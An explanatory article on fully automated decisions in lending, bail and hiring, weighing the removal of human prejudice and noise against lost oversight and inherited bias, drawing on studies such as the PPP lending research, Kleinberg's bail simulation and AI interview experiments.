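# Fully automated decisions: removing human bias while keeping quality control

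## What does it mean to take the human out of the loop?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that officials, managers or doctors used to make, such as whether to lend, whom to interview, who gets a benefit, whom to release before trial, and which patient to treat first. Some of this software follows rules that people wrote. Much of the newer software learns from past cases by finding patterns that link facts about each person to a recorded outcome. Often the software only produces a recommendation, but in a fully automated decision its output takes effect without a person approving it.

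Consumer lending already works this way on a large scale. Upstart, a US company whose models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports that more than 90% of its loans go through "with no human intervention by Upstart". *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*, an article in the trade publication PYMNTS, puts the figure at 91% for the third quarter of 2025.

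One reason to automate decisions is that people judge inconsistently, and some judge with prejudice, while software applies the same rule to everyone. The worry is that software also makes mistakes, and nobody is left to notice them. Weighing the two requires being clear about what the human was doing before automation.

### One lender, three arrangements

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 personal loan applications a month. A model trained on the lender's past loans estimates each applicant's probability of default (failure to repay) from income, debts and credit history. The lender's policy is to lend when the estimate is below 10%.

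With a human in the loop, a loan officer opens each file, sees the model's estimate, and approves or refuses the loan. The applicant hears nothing until the officer acts. At ten minutes a file, reviewing 10,000 applications a month takes about 1,670 hours, the work of ten or eleven full-time officers. At one minute a file, a single officer could handle them all, but that seems too little time to exercise any real judgment.

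With a human on the loop, the system sends out approvals and refusals itself. A supervisor watches the approval rate and a list of unusual cases as they come through, and can hold a decision or stop the system.

With the human out of the loop, the system sends applicants an answer seconds after they apply, and nobody can step in. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, describes this as the system having full control "without the option of human override". Its example is an online shop that recommends food products, where a bad recommendation does little harm. Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, likewise finds the arrangement best suited to quick, standardised, frequent decisions where mistakes have minor consequences.

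Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by the person's causal role. A person in the loop is a "gate", because the process produces no decision without their contribution. A person on the loop is a "switch", who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. In practice, if decisions stop when the responsible officer is off sick, that officer was in the loop, and if they continue, the officer was not. On this account, anyone whose signature is required is in the loop, however routine signing has become. If a lender instead sends out every decision at five o'clock unless someone objects, the officer is on the loop, even when looking at the same screen.

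Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, focus more on how much the person's answer can affect the outcome. They use "trivial monitoring" for a set-up in which the person can only let the process finish or halt it. They group it with on-the-loop arrangements, separate from set-ups in which a person makes the final choice or works back and forth with the machine throughout. At the lender, an officer who can block a refusal letter but cannot turn the refusal into a loan has little power to help the applicant, whatever their job title.

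A human can also review decisions after they are made. Baum and Laux count a weekly audit of the logs as a delayed form of being on the loop, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their term and predicts that such periodic review will become more common. But Baum and Laux point out that a delayed reviewer changes the system's future behaviour, not the decision already made. If a lender refuses an applicant on Monday, an audit on Friday is too late to help that applicant unless somebody reopens the file. A lender with only this kind of review has therefore taken the human out of the loop for individual decisions.

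The literature also uses a fourth phrase, "over the loop", with two meanings. The PDPC uses it as another name for "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses it to describe people who set objectives and review aggregate performance.

### The places where people act

The term "human in the loop" is confusing partly because different fields have used it differently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person must prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and to machine learning, where the person supplies labels and feedback. The weapons usage is the strictest. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition, which covers robots that can deliver force "only with a human command". In machine learning, the term can mean nearly the opposite. Natarajan,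 Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, observe that in many systems with this label, the AI makes the decision and people only label data, advise or correct. Under this usage, a lender could pay staff to label old loan files, let the model make all 10,000 loan decisions, and still truthfully advertise a human in the loop.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, equate that sort of advertising with greenwashing and would rather drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. They have a point, because a loan decision does not circulate the way signals do between a robot's sensors and motors. They advise asking whether the person acts during training or during the decision, and with what effect.

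Whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop, even in the military. *Principles into Practice* considers a missile that finds its target with its own radar after a pilot launches it. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the launch, but not if it covers only the guidance. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* distinguishes a "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, from a "firing loop". A lender also has a policy loop, along with other loops.

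| Where people act | What they do at the lender | With the human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal, the data and the labels | Decide to predict default, define it, pick the past loans to learn from | People still do this |
| Building and retraining the model | Fit the model, test it, replace it when it ages | People still do this, unless the system retrains itself |
| Deciding the case | Approve or refuse one application | Nobody does this |
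| Reviewing results | Compare defaults and refusals with what the lender expected | People do this if the lender arranges it |
| Hearing appeals | Reconsider a refusal when the applicant objects | People do this if the lender arranges it |

Taking the human out of the loop usually removes people only from deciding individual cases. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) stress in *Let Me Take Over* that the process of developing and deploying a system "entirely consists of human decisions". At a lender, for example, people define default, choose which years of loans to train on, and set the cut-off for refusing applicants. Earlier officers also chose who got those loans. If default means "90 days behind at any point in two years", a borrower who missed three payments during a hospital stay and later repaid everything goes into the training data as a defaulter. If 400 applicants a month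 have an estimated default risk between 9% and 10%, whoever lowers the cut-off from 10% to 9% refuses all of them without opening a file. A manager who picks a bad label or threshold affects every applicant, not just those whose files a prejudiced officer would have handled.

Self-retraining removes people from a further step. Many lenders would have an engineer fit a new model, compare it with the old one and approve the change. A self-retraining system refits itself, for example every month on the latest repayments, and puts the new version straight into service. People still have a part in building the model, because they wrote the procedure and chose the schedule, but nobody looks at March's model before it decides March's 10,000 cases. Chiodo and colleagues list "problematic machine evolution or self-adaptation" among the ways the machine part of such a system can fail.

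Appeals bring a person back into individual cases, but only after the decision has taken effect and only for applicants who complain. Whether a decision that can be appealed still counts as "solely automated" is a legal question.

### Automating the paperwork and automating the judgement

A lender can automate much of its work and still leave every judgement to people. Software can fetch an applicant's payroll records, confirm that the stated salary matches, check identity documents and queue the complete files. This process automation saves hours, but an officer still decides whether the applicant is a good risk. The lender automates judgement when a model predicts whether the applicant will default and that prediction determines the decision.

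The same software can inform a decision or make it. The payroll checker supplies information when it flags a mismatch for an officer, but if it closes every mismatched file, it has refused those applicants, even though it predicts nothing and learned nothing from data. Wilson and colleagues make a related distinction between automation that gives people information and automation that issues directives, and complain that talk of loops blurs it.

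Headline figures also obscure what has been automated. Upstart's 90% is a share of loans, so it does not show how many refusals were issued without human review. It also does not show how much of the saving came from faster paperwork and how much from a model's judgement of risk. Only the judgement matters much for bias, because sparing an officer from retyping payslips does not make the officer less prejudiced.

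### Bias, noise and accuracy

Decision bias is error that runs in one direction for a group or a kind of case, such as refusing applicants of one race more often than equally qualified applicants of another. Noise is variation in decisions on similar cases, either between officers or by the same officer on different days. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. You can know an officer's accuracy exactly without knowing how biased or noisy their decisions are.

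Suppose two loan officers, Ames and Brook, each decide the same 200 applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. In each group, 80 applicants would repay and 20 would not. A real lender could not know these repayment numbers, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

| | Ames, group A | Ames, group B | Brook, group A | Brook, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
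| Sound applicants refused | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Unsound applicants approved | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Total errors | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loans approved | 80 | 80 | 90 | 70 |

Each officer makes 20 errors in 200 decisions, an error rate of 10% both overall and within each group. The two groups are equally creditworthy, but Brook lends to 90 people in group A and 70 in group B because all of Brook's mistakes favour A or hurt B.

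Ames shows no bias between the groups, but the table cannot show whether Ames is noisy. The lender would have to send the same files round again to find out. If chance alone picks which files Ames gets wrong, and the number of each kind of mistake stays the same, only about 3 of the 20 mistakes would recur, and about 34 of the 200 applicants would get a different answer. If Brook's bias is steady, Brook would make the same 20 mistakes again.

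Brook has counterparts in the research literature. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes two hypothetical loan managers. One is unjustifiably lenient to applicants of his own racial group. The other gives too much weight to small risks and so is too strict with the safest borrowers. This second bias applies to a kind of case and need not involve a group. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) estimates bias from the decisions of staff at a micro-lending platform. It distinguishes bias from preference (roughly, disliking a group) from bias from belief (roughly, thinking the group is a worse risk).

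When the judgement is a number, the two kinds of error add up to its mean squared error, which equals bias squared plus variance (*The risk of bias in denoising methods*, 2022). Suppose an applicant's true risk of default is 10%. An officer who always says 14% has a mean squared error of 16, all of it bias. An officer who says 6% half the time and 14% the other half has the same mean squared error, all of it variance.

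Bias and chance error need to be distinguished because they respond to different remedies. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's fixed bias, and a chance error that is new for each score. Averaging several judges reduces the chance error, but it does not reduce a bias they all share and does little to reduce biases that are similar. If the judges' biases have a correlation of ρ, averaging k judges leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/k of the variance in one judge's bias. For twelve judges trained so alike that ρ is 0.9, the panel removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while its chance error falls to 0.29 of one judge's. These figures follow from the model and are not measurements of real panels, but they suggest that twelve loan officers who went through the same training could agree with each other and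 still be almost as biased as one.

A cut-off turns a judge's bias into a difference in quality between the successful applicants from each group. Suppose the judge raises one group's scores by b and lowers the other's by b. An applicant from the penalised group then needs an unbiased score 2b higher than one from the favoured group to pass. The gap in true quality at the cut-off is smaller, 2bλ, because high scores are partly luck. Here λ is the share of the variation in unbiased scores that reflects true quality. In one of Arbuzov's calculations, the penalised group's successful applicants have an average 34% chance of doing well, against 18% for the favoured group's. The formula assumes that the groups have the same average quality. If they don't, a gap alone does not prove bias.

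Arbuzov uses "noise" only for chance variation from one occasion to the next, and notes that Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors also count lasting differences between judges. The wider meaning is more useful for a lender looking at its whole staff. If two officers have opposite prejudices and equal caseloads, approval rates may be equal between the groups, but each applicant's chances still depend on which officer reviews the file. Each officer's bias is then noise at the level of the institution. A single fixed model removes this noise because it gives the same file the same answer every time, but any bias it has affects all 10,000 applicants in the same direction.

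### Checking a sample and approving every item

A bolt factory usually measures a sample from each batch against a standard, rather than having an inspector approve every bolt. If too many fail, it holds the batch or adjusts the machine. Quality control means planned checks of outputs against a standard, with an action that follows when they fail to meet it. The lender could have experienced staff work through a random sample of 200 of the month's 10,000 decisions, and suspend the model if more than an agreed number are wrong.

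Approving every application has a different purpose from reviewing a sample. The approving officer tries to get each case right before it takes effect, and can override a wrong decision. The reviewer checks whether the process is sound and responds to faults with a rule-level correction, such as a new threshold, a repaired data feed or a retrained model. The reviewer doesn't examine the other 9,800 applicants' cases individually, but those applicants benefit if the sample exposes a fault that affects them all. Natarajan and colleagues make a similar distinction for manufacturing. In their table, software detects known defects and inspectors confirm where necessary, while people design the quality assurance strategy from the patterns that emerge.

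Neither approving each decision nor reviewing aggregate results completely replaces the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval of each decision as the strongest control but also the slowest, and says it becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high; review of aggregate results copes with volume but "sees individual harm late". A lender that removes its officers can still have quality control, but it loses the chance for a person to catch an occasional mistake before the decision letter goes out.

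The discretion that lets a loan officer correct the model's mistakes also lets the officer act on prejudice. For example, if the payroll feed records an applicant's monthly salary as an annual one and the model refuses the loan, an officer who reads the payslip can see the mistake and lend anyway. But an officer can also override the model because of an applicant's surname, and removing the officer removes both uses of that power. Suppose officers override the model in 500 of the 10,000 cases each month, rightly in 300 and wrongly in 200, and most of the wrong overrides are refusals of creditworthy applicants from group B. Without the officers, the lender would make 100 more errors a month, but the officers' prejudice would no longer affect group B.

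## Does removing the human decision-maker remove human bias?

Replacing a person with a fixed model removes the noise in human decisions, but it is harder to tell whether it also removes the bias or carries it over. Much of the research people cite on this question measured accuracy and only touched on bias.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas decades before software decided on loans. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which trained professionals and simple statistical rules predicted the same outcomes, such as who would complete a training course or break parole. The rule did at least as well in all but one. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63,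 the expert was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Experts did relatively worse when they had interview material, which is a concern for employers who hire by interview.

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had each read the personality-test profiles of 861 patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a simple formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the test scores. Although he didn't use the patients' true diagnoses to fit the formulas, most of the formulas predicted those diagnoses better than the psychologists did. Robyn Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979) that the psychologists' ratings had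 an average correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnosis, compared with 0.31 for the formulas. A formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46.

An imitation can beat the original because it leaves out the original's chance errors. Suppose a loan officer's score for an applicant is J = M + E, where M is what the officer's usual way of weighing a file would give and E is a chance error, unrelated to M or to whether the applicant repays. Writing Y for repayment and r for correlation,

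r(J, Y) = r(M, Y) × r(J, M).

If an officer's usual rule has a correlation of 0.40 with repayment, and the officer's actual scores have a correlation of 0.8 with that rule, the actual scores have a correlation of only 0.32 with repayment. Applying the rule mechanically raises this to 0.40. This assumes that E is pure chance. If the officer departs from the rule because of real information in the file, such as a payslip that contradicts the data feed, E also contains some insight, which the formula discards along with the noise. Goldberg's result suggests that those psychologists lost more accuracy through noise than they gained through such insight.

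The officer's bias is part of M, so a formula that imitates the officer keeps it. Brook's mistakes all favoured group A or hurt group B. A formula fitted to Brook's decisions would reproduce that bias wherever the files contain information that distinguishes the two groups. The old literature therefore gives good reason to expect a formula to make fewer errors, but hardly any reason to expect those errors to be fairer.

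### Loans with no risk to judge

The best evidence that automation can remove prejudice comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, an emergency programme that lent about $800 billion to US businesses through private lenders during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government set each loan at 2.5 times the firm's monthly payroll, fixed the interest rate at 1%, covered all losses and paid the lender a fee. Lenders therefore had almost nothing to predict and no need to worry about default, but many had to choose whom to serve, because some received 100 or even 1,000 times their normal volume of applications.

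Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, inferred business owners' race from their names and locations for 4.2 million of these loans. Fintech lenders, which work online and were the most automated, made 26.5% of their loans to Black-owned firms. The share was 6.2% at the four largest US banks and 3.3% at small banks, where staff still did much of the processing by hand. Fintech lenders made 17.4% of all the loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned firms.

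Lenders differ in many ways besides automation, so these shares prove little by themselves. Howell and colleagues also followed 20 small and medium-sized banks that handed their loan processing to outside software partway through the programme. The main supplier's software read tax filings, checked for fraud and eligibility, made a decision and sent the paperwork back to the bank. Customers saw the same website as before. Before the switch, 4.4% of these banks' loans went to Black-owned firms. Afterwards, that share rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate. The share had followed the same trend in both groups until the switch.

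The third test used Lendio, an online marketplace that collected complete applications and forwarded them to lenders. Applicants could not choose where their applications went. According to Lendio's executives, the routing was random once an application met a lender's limits on loan size, location and capacity. Among 278,404 forwarded applications, those that went only to fintech lenders showed no racial gap in the chance of getting a loan from the lender that received the application. Among those that went only to conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get one than similar firms with other owners, and 5.6 points less likely at small banks. Fintech lenders funded a smaller share of Lendio's applications than conventional lenders did, so greater generosity does not explain the difference. The routing also affected whether firms got a loan at all,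 as Black-owned firms whose applications went only to conventional lenders were 5.8 points more likely to end up without one.

#### Three ways automation could close the gap

Only part of this has to do with prejudice. Howell and colleagues consider three routes by which automation could raise lending to Black-owned firms:

- Processing a loan costs less, so small loans become worth making. The fee was a percentage of the loan, and Black-owned firms' loans averaged about $24,000, against $110,000 for White-owned firms.
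- An online lender can reach firms in places with few bank branches, where more of the firms are Black-owned.
- Staff no longer choose whose application to process first, so they have less opportunity to discriminate.

The first two would operate even if every loan officer were fair. To see how much they explain, Howell and colleagues compared Black-owned firms with other firms that were increasingly similar to them.

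| What the compared loans have in common | How much likelier a Black-owned firm's loan was to come from a fintech lender |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.7 points |
| Week of approval | 26.0 points |
| Week and loan size | 23.2 points |
| Week and postal area | 20.7 points |
| Week and industry | 21.9 points |
| Week, type of business and whether it has employees | 22.4 points |
| All of the above | 12.1 points |

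Among loans approved in the same week, the firms' characteristics account for just over half of the gap. At the 20 banks that automated, the same adjustments reduce the effect from 6 points to 4.3, an increase that still nearly doubles the original share.

The remaining gap could reflect factors nobody measured. The case for calling much of it discrimination rests on two further facts. First, the Lendio gap appeared among completed applications that the firms had not addressed to any particular lender. Second, Black-owned firms relied more on fintech lenders in areas with more hostility to Black people, and bank automation helped them more there. Howell and colleagues measured this hostility in six ways, including racist Google searches, tests of implicit bias and residential segregation. The automation effect was about 20% larger in areas that scored one standard deviation higher on the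 implicit-bias test. For the 20 banks, the result was statistically significant on four of the six measures and in the same direction on the other two.

Because the government covers every default, a loan officer who thinks Black-owned firms are more likely to default has no financial reason to act on that belief, so any remaining discrimination probably comes from dislike. Banks might still have favoured firms that looked like profitable future customers, but controlling for firms' revenues and cash flows did not change the racial pattern.

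Howell and colleagues state that they studied process automation, not models that predict default. For the hypothetical lender, their findings show what happens when staff stop choosing which files to open. A default model could be badly biased, and this programme would not have revealed it. One co-author works for Ocrolus, which processes documents for lenders and supplied some of the data.

Taking staff out of the programme's lending process may have removed scrutiny as well as prejudice. Howell and colleagues found no evidence that differences in fraud explain the racial pattern, but that does not mean automated lenders were good at catching fraud. John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Prateek Mahajan found in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (2023) that signs of misreporting, such as unregistered businesses and implausibly high pay per employee, were concentrated at certain fintech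 lenders.

### Mortgages, where the software sets a price

Discrimination in mortgage lending is normally hard to detect because a higher interest rate might reflect a higher risk of default. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, addressed this by studying loans whose default risk the lender doesn't bear. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, take on the default risk of many US mortgages in exchange for fees that depend on facts such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. If two borrowers have the same fee, the lender has no risk-based reason to charge one of them more interest.

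Black and Latino borrowers nonetheless paid more, both on these Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans and on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency. Bartlett and colleagues estimated the extra cost at over $450 million a year. Taking away the face-to-face meeting made little difference on the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, where the gap at fintech lenders was similar to the gap elsewhere. It helped on FHA loans, where fintech lenders had smaller gaps on mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and on refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

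The results for approvals looked better than those for prices. In a 2019 working paper, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that lenders would have approved between 0.74 and 1.3 million more minority applications from 2009 to 2015 if there had been no discrimination. They found no discrimination in fintech lenders' approvals. In the same version, they estimated that minority borrowers paid an extra 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) in interest on purchase mortgages, or about $240 in the first year of a $300,000 loan. That is a small sum for one household, but it recurs every year and across a very large market.

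An algorithm may approve people evenly but charge them unevenly. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that pricing software may charge more where competition is weak, or to borrowers who are unlikely to shop around. Suppose two borrowers are equally risky, but one collects four quotes and the other takes the first offer. A model fitted to past offers will predict that the first borrower will reject 6.0% and the second will accept 6.2%. If minority borrowers have fewer lenders nearby, or compare fewer offers, they will pay more on average even if nobody at the lender dislikes them.

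Automation can remove a loan officer's prejudice, but the lender still wants to earn as much as it can on each loan. Software may help it do so more thoroughly than an employee with a rate sheet could. The even approvals are also consistent with this motive, because a lender loses money when it refuses a sound borrower and makes money when it overcharges one.

### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

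The mortgage comparison depended on a government-backed company taking the risk. Usually the decision is a prediction, and in those cases it is hard to find out whether a machine would predict better than a person.

If the hypothetical lender refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 applicants, it never learns which of the 3,000 would have repaid. This is the selective-labels problem. The 3,000 include any creditworthy applicants whom officers refused out of prejudice, so the lender has no repayment records that would expose those mistakes. It also cannot check whether a new model would have been right to accept some of them.

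Using only the 7,000 accepted applicants can also mislead. Suppose officers lend to low earners only if they have a convincing letter from an employer, and the database doesn't include the letters. The accepted low earners repay well because the officers chose them carefully. A model trained on the database would then predict that low earners generally repay well, and a lender that relied on it would approve many who have no such letter.

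*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines this problem in New York City, where judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. There was already good reason to think that judges were noisy. Mullainathan, a co-author, has since written that similar defendants fare very differently before different judges, and that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on arrests from 2008 to 2013 to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. The risk of failing to appear is the only legal ground for the decision in New York City, according to a US government digest of the research, published by the Bureau of Justice Assistance and also titled *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*.

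Researchers can observe outcomes only for defendants whom a judge released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the fact that some judges release far more people than others, even though courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. In an invented example, two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 91 fail to appear. The model then picks the 200 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 for jail. If 70 of those 200 were among the people who failed to appear, the remaining 700 include 65 who failed to appear. This leaves 300 of the 1,000 defendants in jail, the same number as under the strict judge, with 26 fewer failures to appear. The calculation uses only observed outcomes, because the lenient judge released everyone the model had to rank.

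The method can test decisions to jail people whom a lenient judge released, but not decisions to release people whom even lenient judges jailed. To re-rank all defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, using data on released defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

On that basis, they calculated that following the model's ranking could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no rise in failures to appear. Part of the gain comes from extreme cases. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated Goldberg's approach with modern methods, training a second model to predict what the judges themselves would do, and it also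 made better decisions than the judges. Whatever judges were responding to beyond the case file, such as a defendant's manner in court, seems to have hurt their predictions more than it helped.

These are mainly gains in accuracy. The model's unadjusted ranking barely changed the racial makeup of the people jailed. Roughly nine in ten would have been Black or Hispanic, much as under the judges. When Kleinberg and colleagues required equal release rates across racial groups, the simulated cut in failures to appear was still about 23%. Fairer results were therefore possible with little loss in performance, but replacing the judges with the best available prediction did not produce them without that added requirement.

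These results come from a simulation in which no judge or court took part, so they cannot show what would happen if one did. Judges might ignore the predictions, as they often do in places that supply them. The estimates for jailed defendants could be too optimistic if judges had noticed real dangers that the files omit. Kleinberg and colleagues also treated the decision as a choice between release and jail, leaving out bail amounts, which often keep poor defendants in jail. Judges may also care about things other than the outcome the model predicted, such as a defendant's children, in which case some of their apparent errors are differences in values.

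Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, has since tried to separate errors from values, using 758,027 pretrial decisions from New York City. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his main result, that at least 32% of the judges made decisions inconsistent with expected-utility maximisation. Roughly, this means that accurate predictions and a consistent way of weighing the harm of jail against the risk of release could not together explain their choices. Because the figure is a minimum, the other judges may have erred too. Still, the claim is more cautious than the headline gains of 2018 because it allows judges to have their own priorities.

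Results from a custom-built research model may also overstate how well the tools that courts use perform. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants. In a 2018 comparison, it predicted reoffending no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task, according to *Psychological AI*. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, found that people do worse against such tools when they aren't told after each case whether they were right, which is closer to a judge's position. Even so, a lender or court can't assume that the product it buys will do as well as the model in a research paper.

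### Hiring, one stage at a time

Two recent field experiments tested automation on real job applicants, so neither had to rely on simulating what people would have done. However, they automated different stages of hiring.

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company received about 70,000 applications and randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent, built on a large language model, followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Afterwards everyone took a standardised test. A human recruiter then reviewed each applicant's interview and test and decided whether to make an offer.

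Of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, an increase of 12%. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later. About 60% of the company's recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. A 2026 version of the paper by Jabarian and Henkel reports that the extra hires were no less productive.

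Jabarian and Henkel attribute the improvement largely to less variation between interviews. Recruiters each interview in their own way, which adds noise to what the company knows about each applicant. The AI covered the required topics more consistently while still asking follow-up questions, though the difference in coverage was modest, with 42% of AI interviews counting as comprehensive against 39% of human ones. Separating the interviewer from the judge may also have contributed, since recruiters judged the interviews they conducted and the AI did not. The experiment does not isolate the effect of this separation.

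The experiment's evidence on bias comes from a survey in which 5.98% of applicants interviewed by a human reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI. The survey measures how applicants felt they were treated, and the AI's figure may be lower because people don't expect software to be sexist. It does not show whether equally good men and women were equally likely to get an offer, and humans still made the offers. The practical problems were not negligible, as 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and 7% of interviews had technical trouble. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job.

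Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, also automated the judging. They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Most applicants were invited to record answers to set interview questions with no interviewer present. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then separately scored the same 1,019 completed interviews. Comparing their scores comes much closer to testing what happens when software replaces a person's judgement.

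The AI and the recruiters favoured different applicants. On average, the AI scored women a quarter of a standard deviation above men, while the recruiters scored them about a tenth below, a difference that was only borderline significant. The AI also scored Black, Hispanic and Native American or Pacific Islander applicants higher than the recruiters did.

| | Everyone who completed an interview | Recruiters' top quarter | AI's top quarter |
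|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Black, Hispanic and Native American or Pacific Islander applicants | 32% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

A shortlist of the AI's top tenth was only 42.2% male. The recruiters had no distinct top tenth because they gave so many applicants the same high score that the cut-offs for the top tenth and top quarter coincided.

The shortlists alone can't show whether the recruiters were biased against women and the AI corrected for it. The recruiters' list is closer to the mix of men and women who completed the interviews, and the AI's list has a higher share of women. The women who completed the interviews may have been better candidates than the men, and the recruiters missed it, or the AI may have overrated the women. We would need an independent measure of how good the applicants were to decide between these explanations.

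Avery and colleagues checked LinkedIn about a year later to see whether candidates had found a new job or role. An AI score one standard deviation higher went with a 7.2 percentage point higher chance of having found one, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. When both scores were included in the same calculation, the figures were 6.8 points for the AI and 0.9 for the recruiters, although the difference between them was statistically weak. The AI's advantage was clearer in predicting who would hold a senior job. Neither set of scores predicted outcomes well, and the AI's explained only about 2% of the variation in who found new work.

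The recruiters also showed signs of the faults that the older literature predicts. Their scores shifted with the time of day, and their marks for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their marks for each later one, compared with roughly 0.5 for the AI. Avery and colleagues interpret this correlation as anchoring, in which a first impression influences later marks. Some of it could reflect real ability, since strong candidates tend to answer every question well, but the AI scored the same answers and its marks varied more between them.

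Scores that predict success better overall can still be biased. Avery and colleagues checked whether the scores predicted success equally strongly for men and women, and found no difference. This test compares slopes, or how much the chance of success rises with the score. Suppose each extra standard deviation of score adds 7 percentage points to anyone's chance of a new job, but women's chance is 5 points lower than that of men with the same score, such as 40% rather than 45%. The slopes would be identical, but the AI would be overrating women by this measure of success. If the gap were reversed, it would be underrating them. The test for bias is whether men and women with the same score go on to do equally well, though the result would also reflect any prejudice among the employers making those later hiring decisions.

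The recorded interviews also changed who stayed in the applicant pool. Only 40% of applicants invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live online interview. In a comparison group that faced no interview at this stage, 85% confirmed that they wanted to continue. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, and a follow-up experiment with other jobseekers suggested that people see the format as less fair and assume they face more competition. Recorded interviews and automated scoring therefore had opposite effects for women. An employer that adopted recorded interviews but kept recruiters to score them would have lost a larger share of women than men at the interview stage and, judging by these recruiters' scores, would not have made up for that loss at the scoring stage.

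## What bias remains when the machine decides alone?

Replacing a loan officer with a model removes any prejudice that officer would have brought to future decisions. Any prejudice that earlier officers left in the lender's records remains, and a model can also be biased in ways that don't come from anyone's prejudice. Each kind of bias needs a different fix.

### Labels that record past judgements

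The label is the recorded outcome or past judgement that a model learns to predict. The easiest label to obtain is often someone's opinion, such as an officer's rating of past applicants or a manager's appraisal of past recruits.

Suppose the hypothetical lender has old files on 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group, 600 would have repaid. The officers judged everyone correctly, except that they marked all applicants from one district as unsound. Only members of group B live there, and 150 of these applicants would have repaid.

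| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 600 | 600 |
| Applicants the officers marked as sound | 600 | 450 |
| Applicants approved by a model that predicts the marks perfectly | 600 | 450 |
| Sound applicants the model refuses | 0 | 150 |

The officers approved 60% of group A and 45% of group B, and the model keeps that 15-point gap after they stop making decisions. The lender's own test would show no errors, because the model's predictions match the officers' decisions in all 2,000 cases. But the predictions match what the applicants would actually have done in 1,850 cases, or 92.5%, and all 150 errors are in group B.

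Training on repayment takes the officers' opinions out of the label. But the officers never lent to anyone in the district, so the lender has no repayment records from there (the selective-labels problem again). Suppose the model uses only income and debts, and the lender has enough records of repaid and defaulted loans for the model to learn how these predict repayment. The 150 then look just like borrowers who repaid, so the model approves them and the gap closes. If the model also uses the district, it may rate the district as risky or safe with no loans from there to support either rating.

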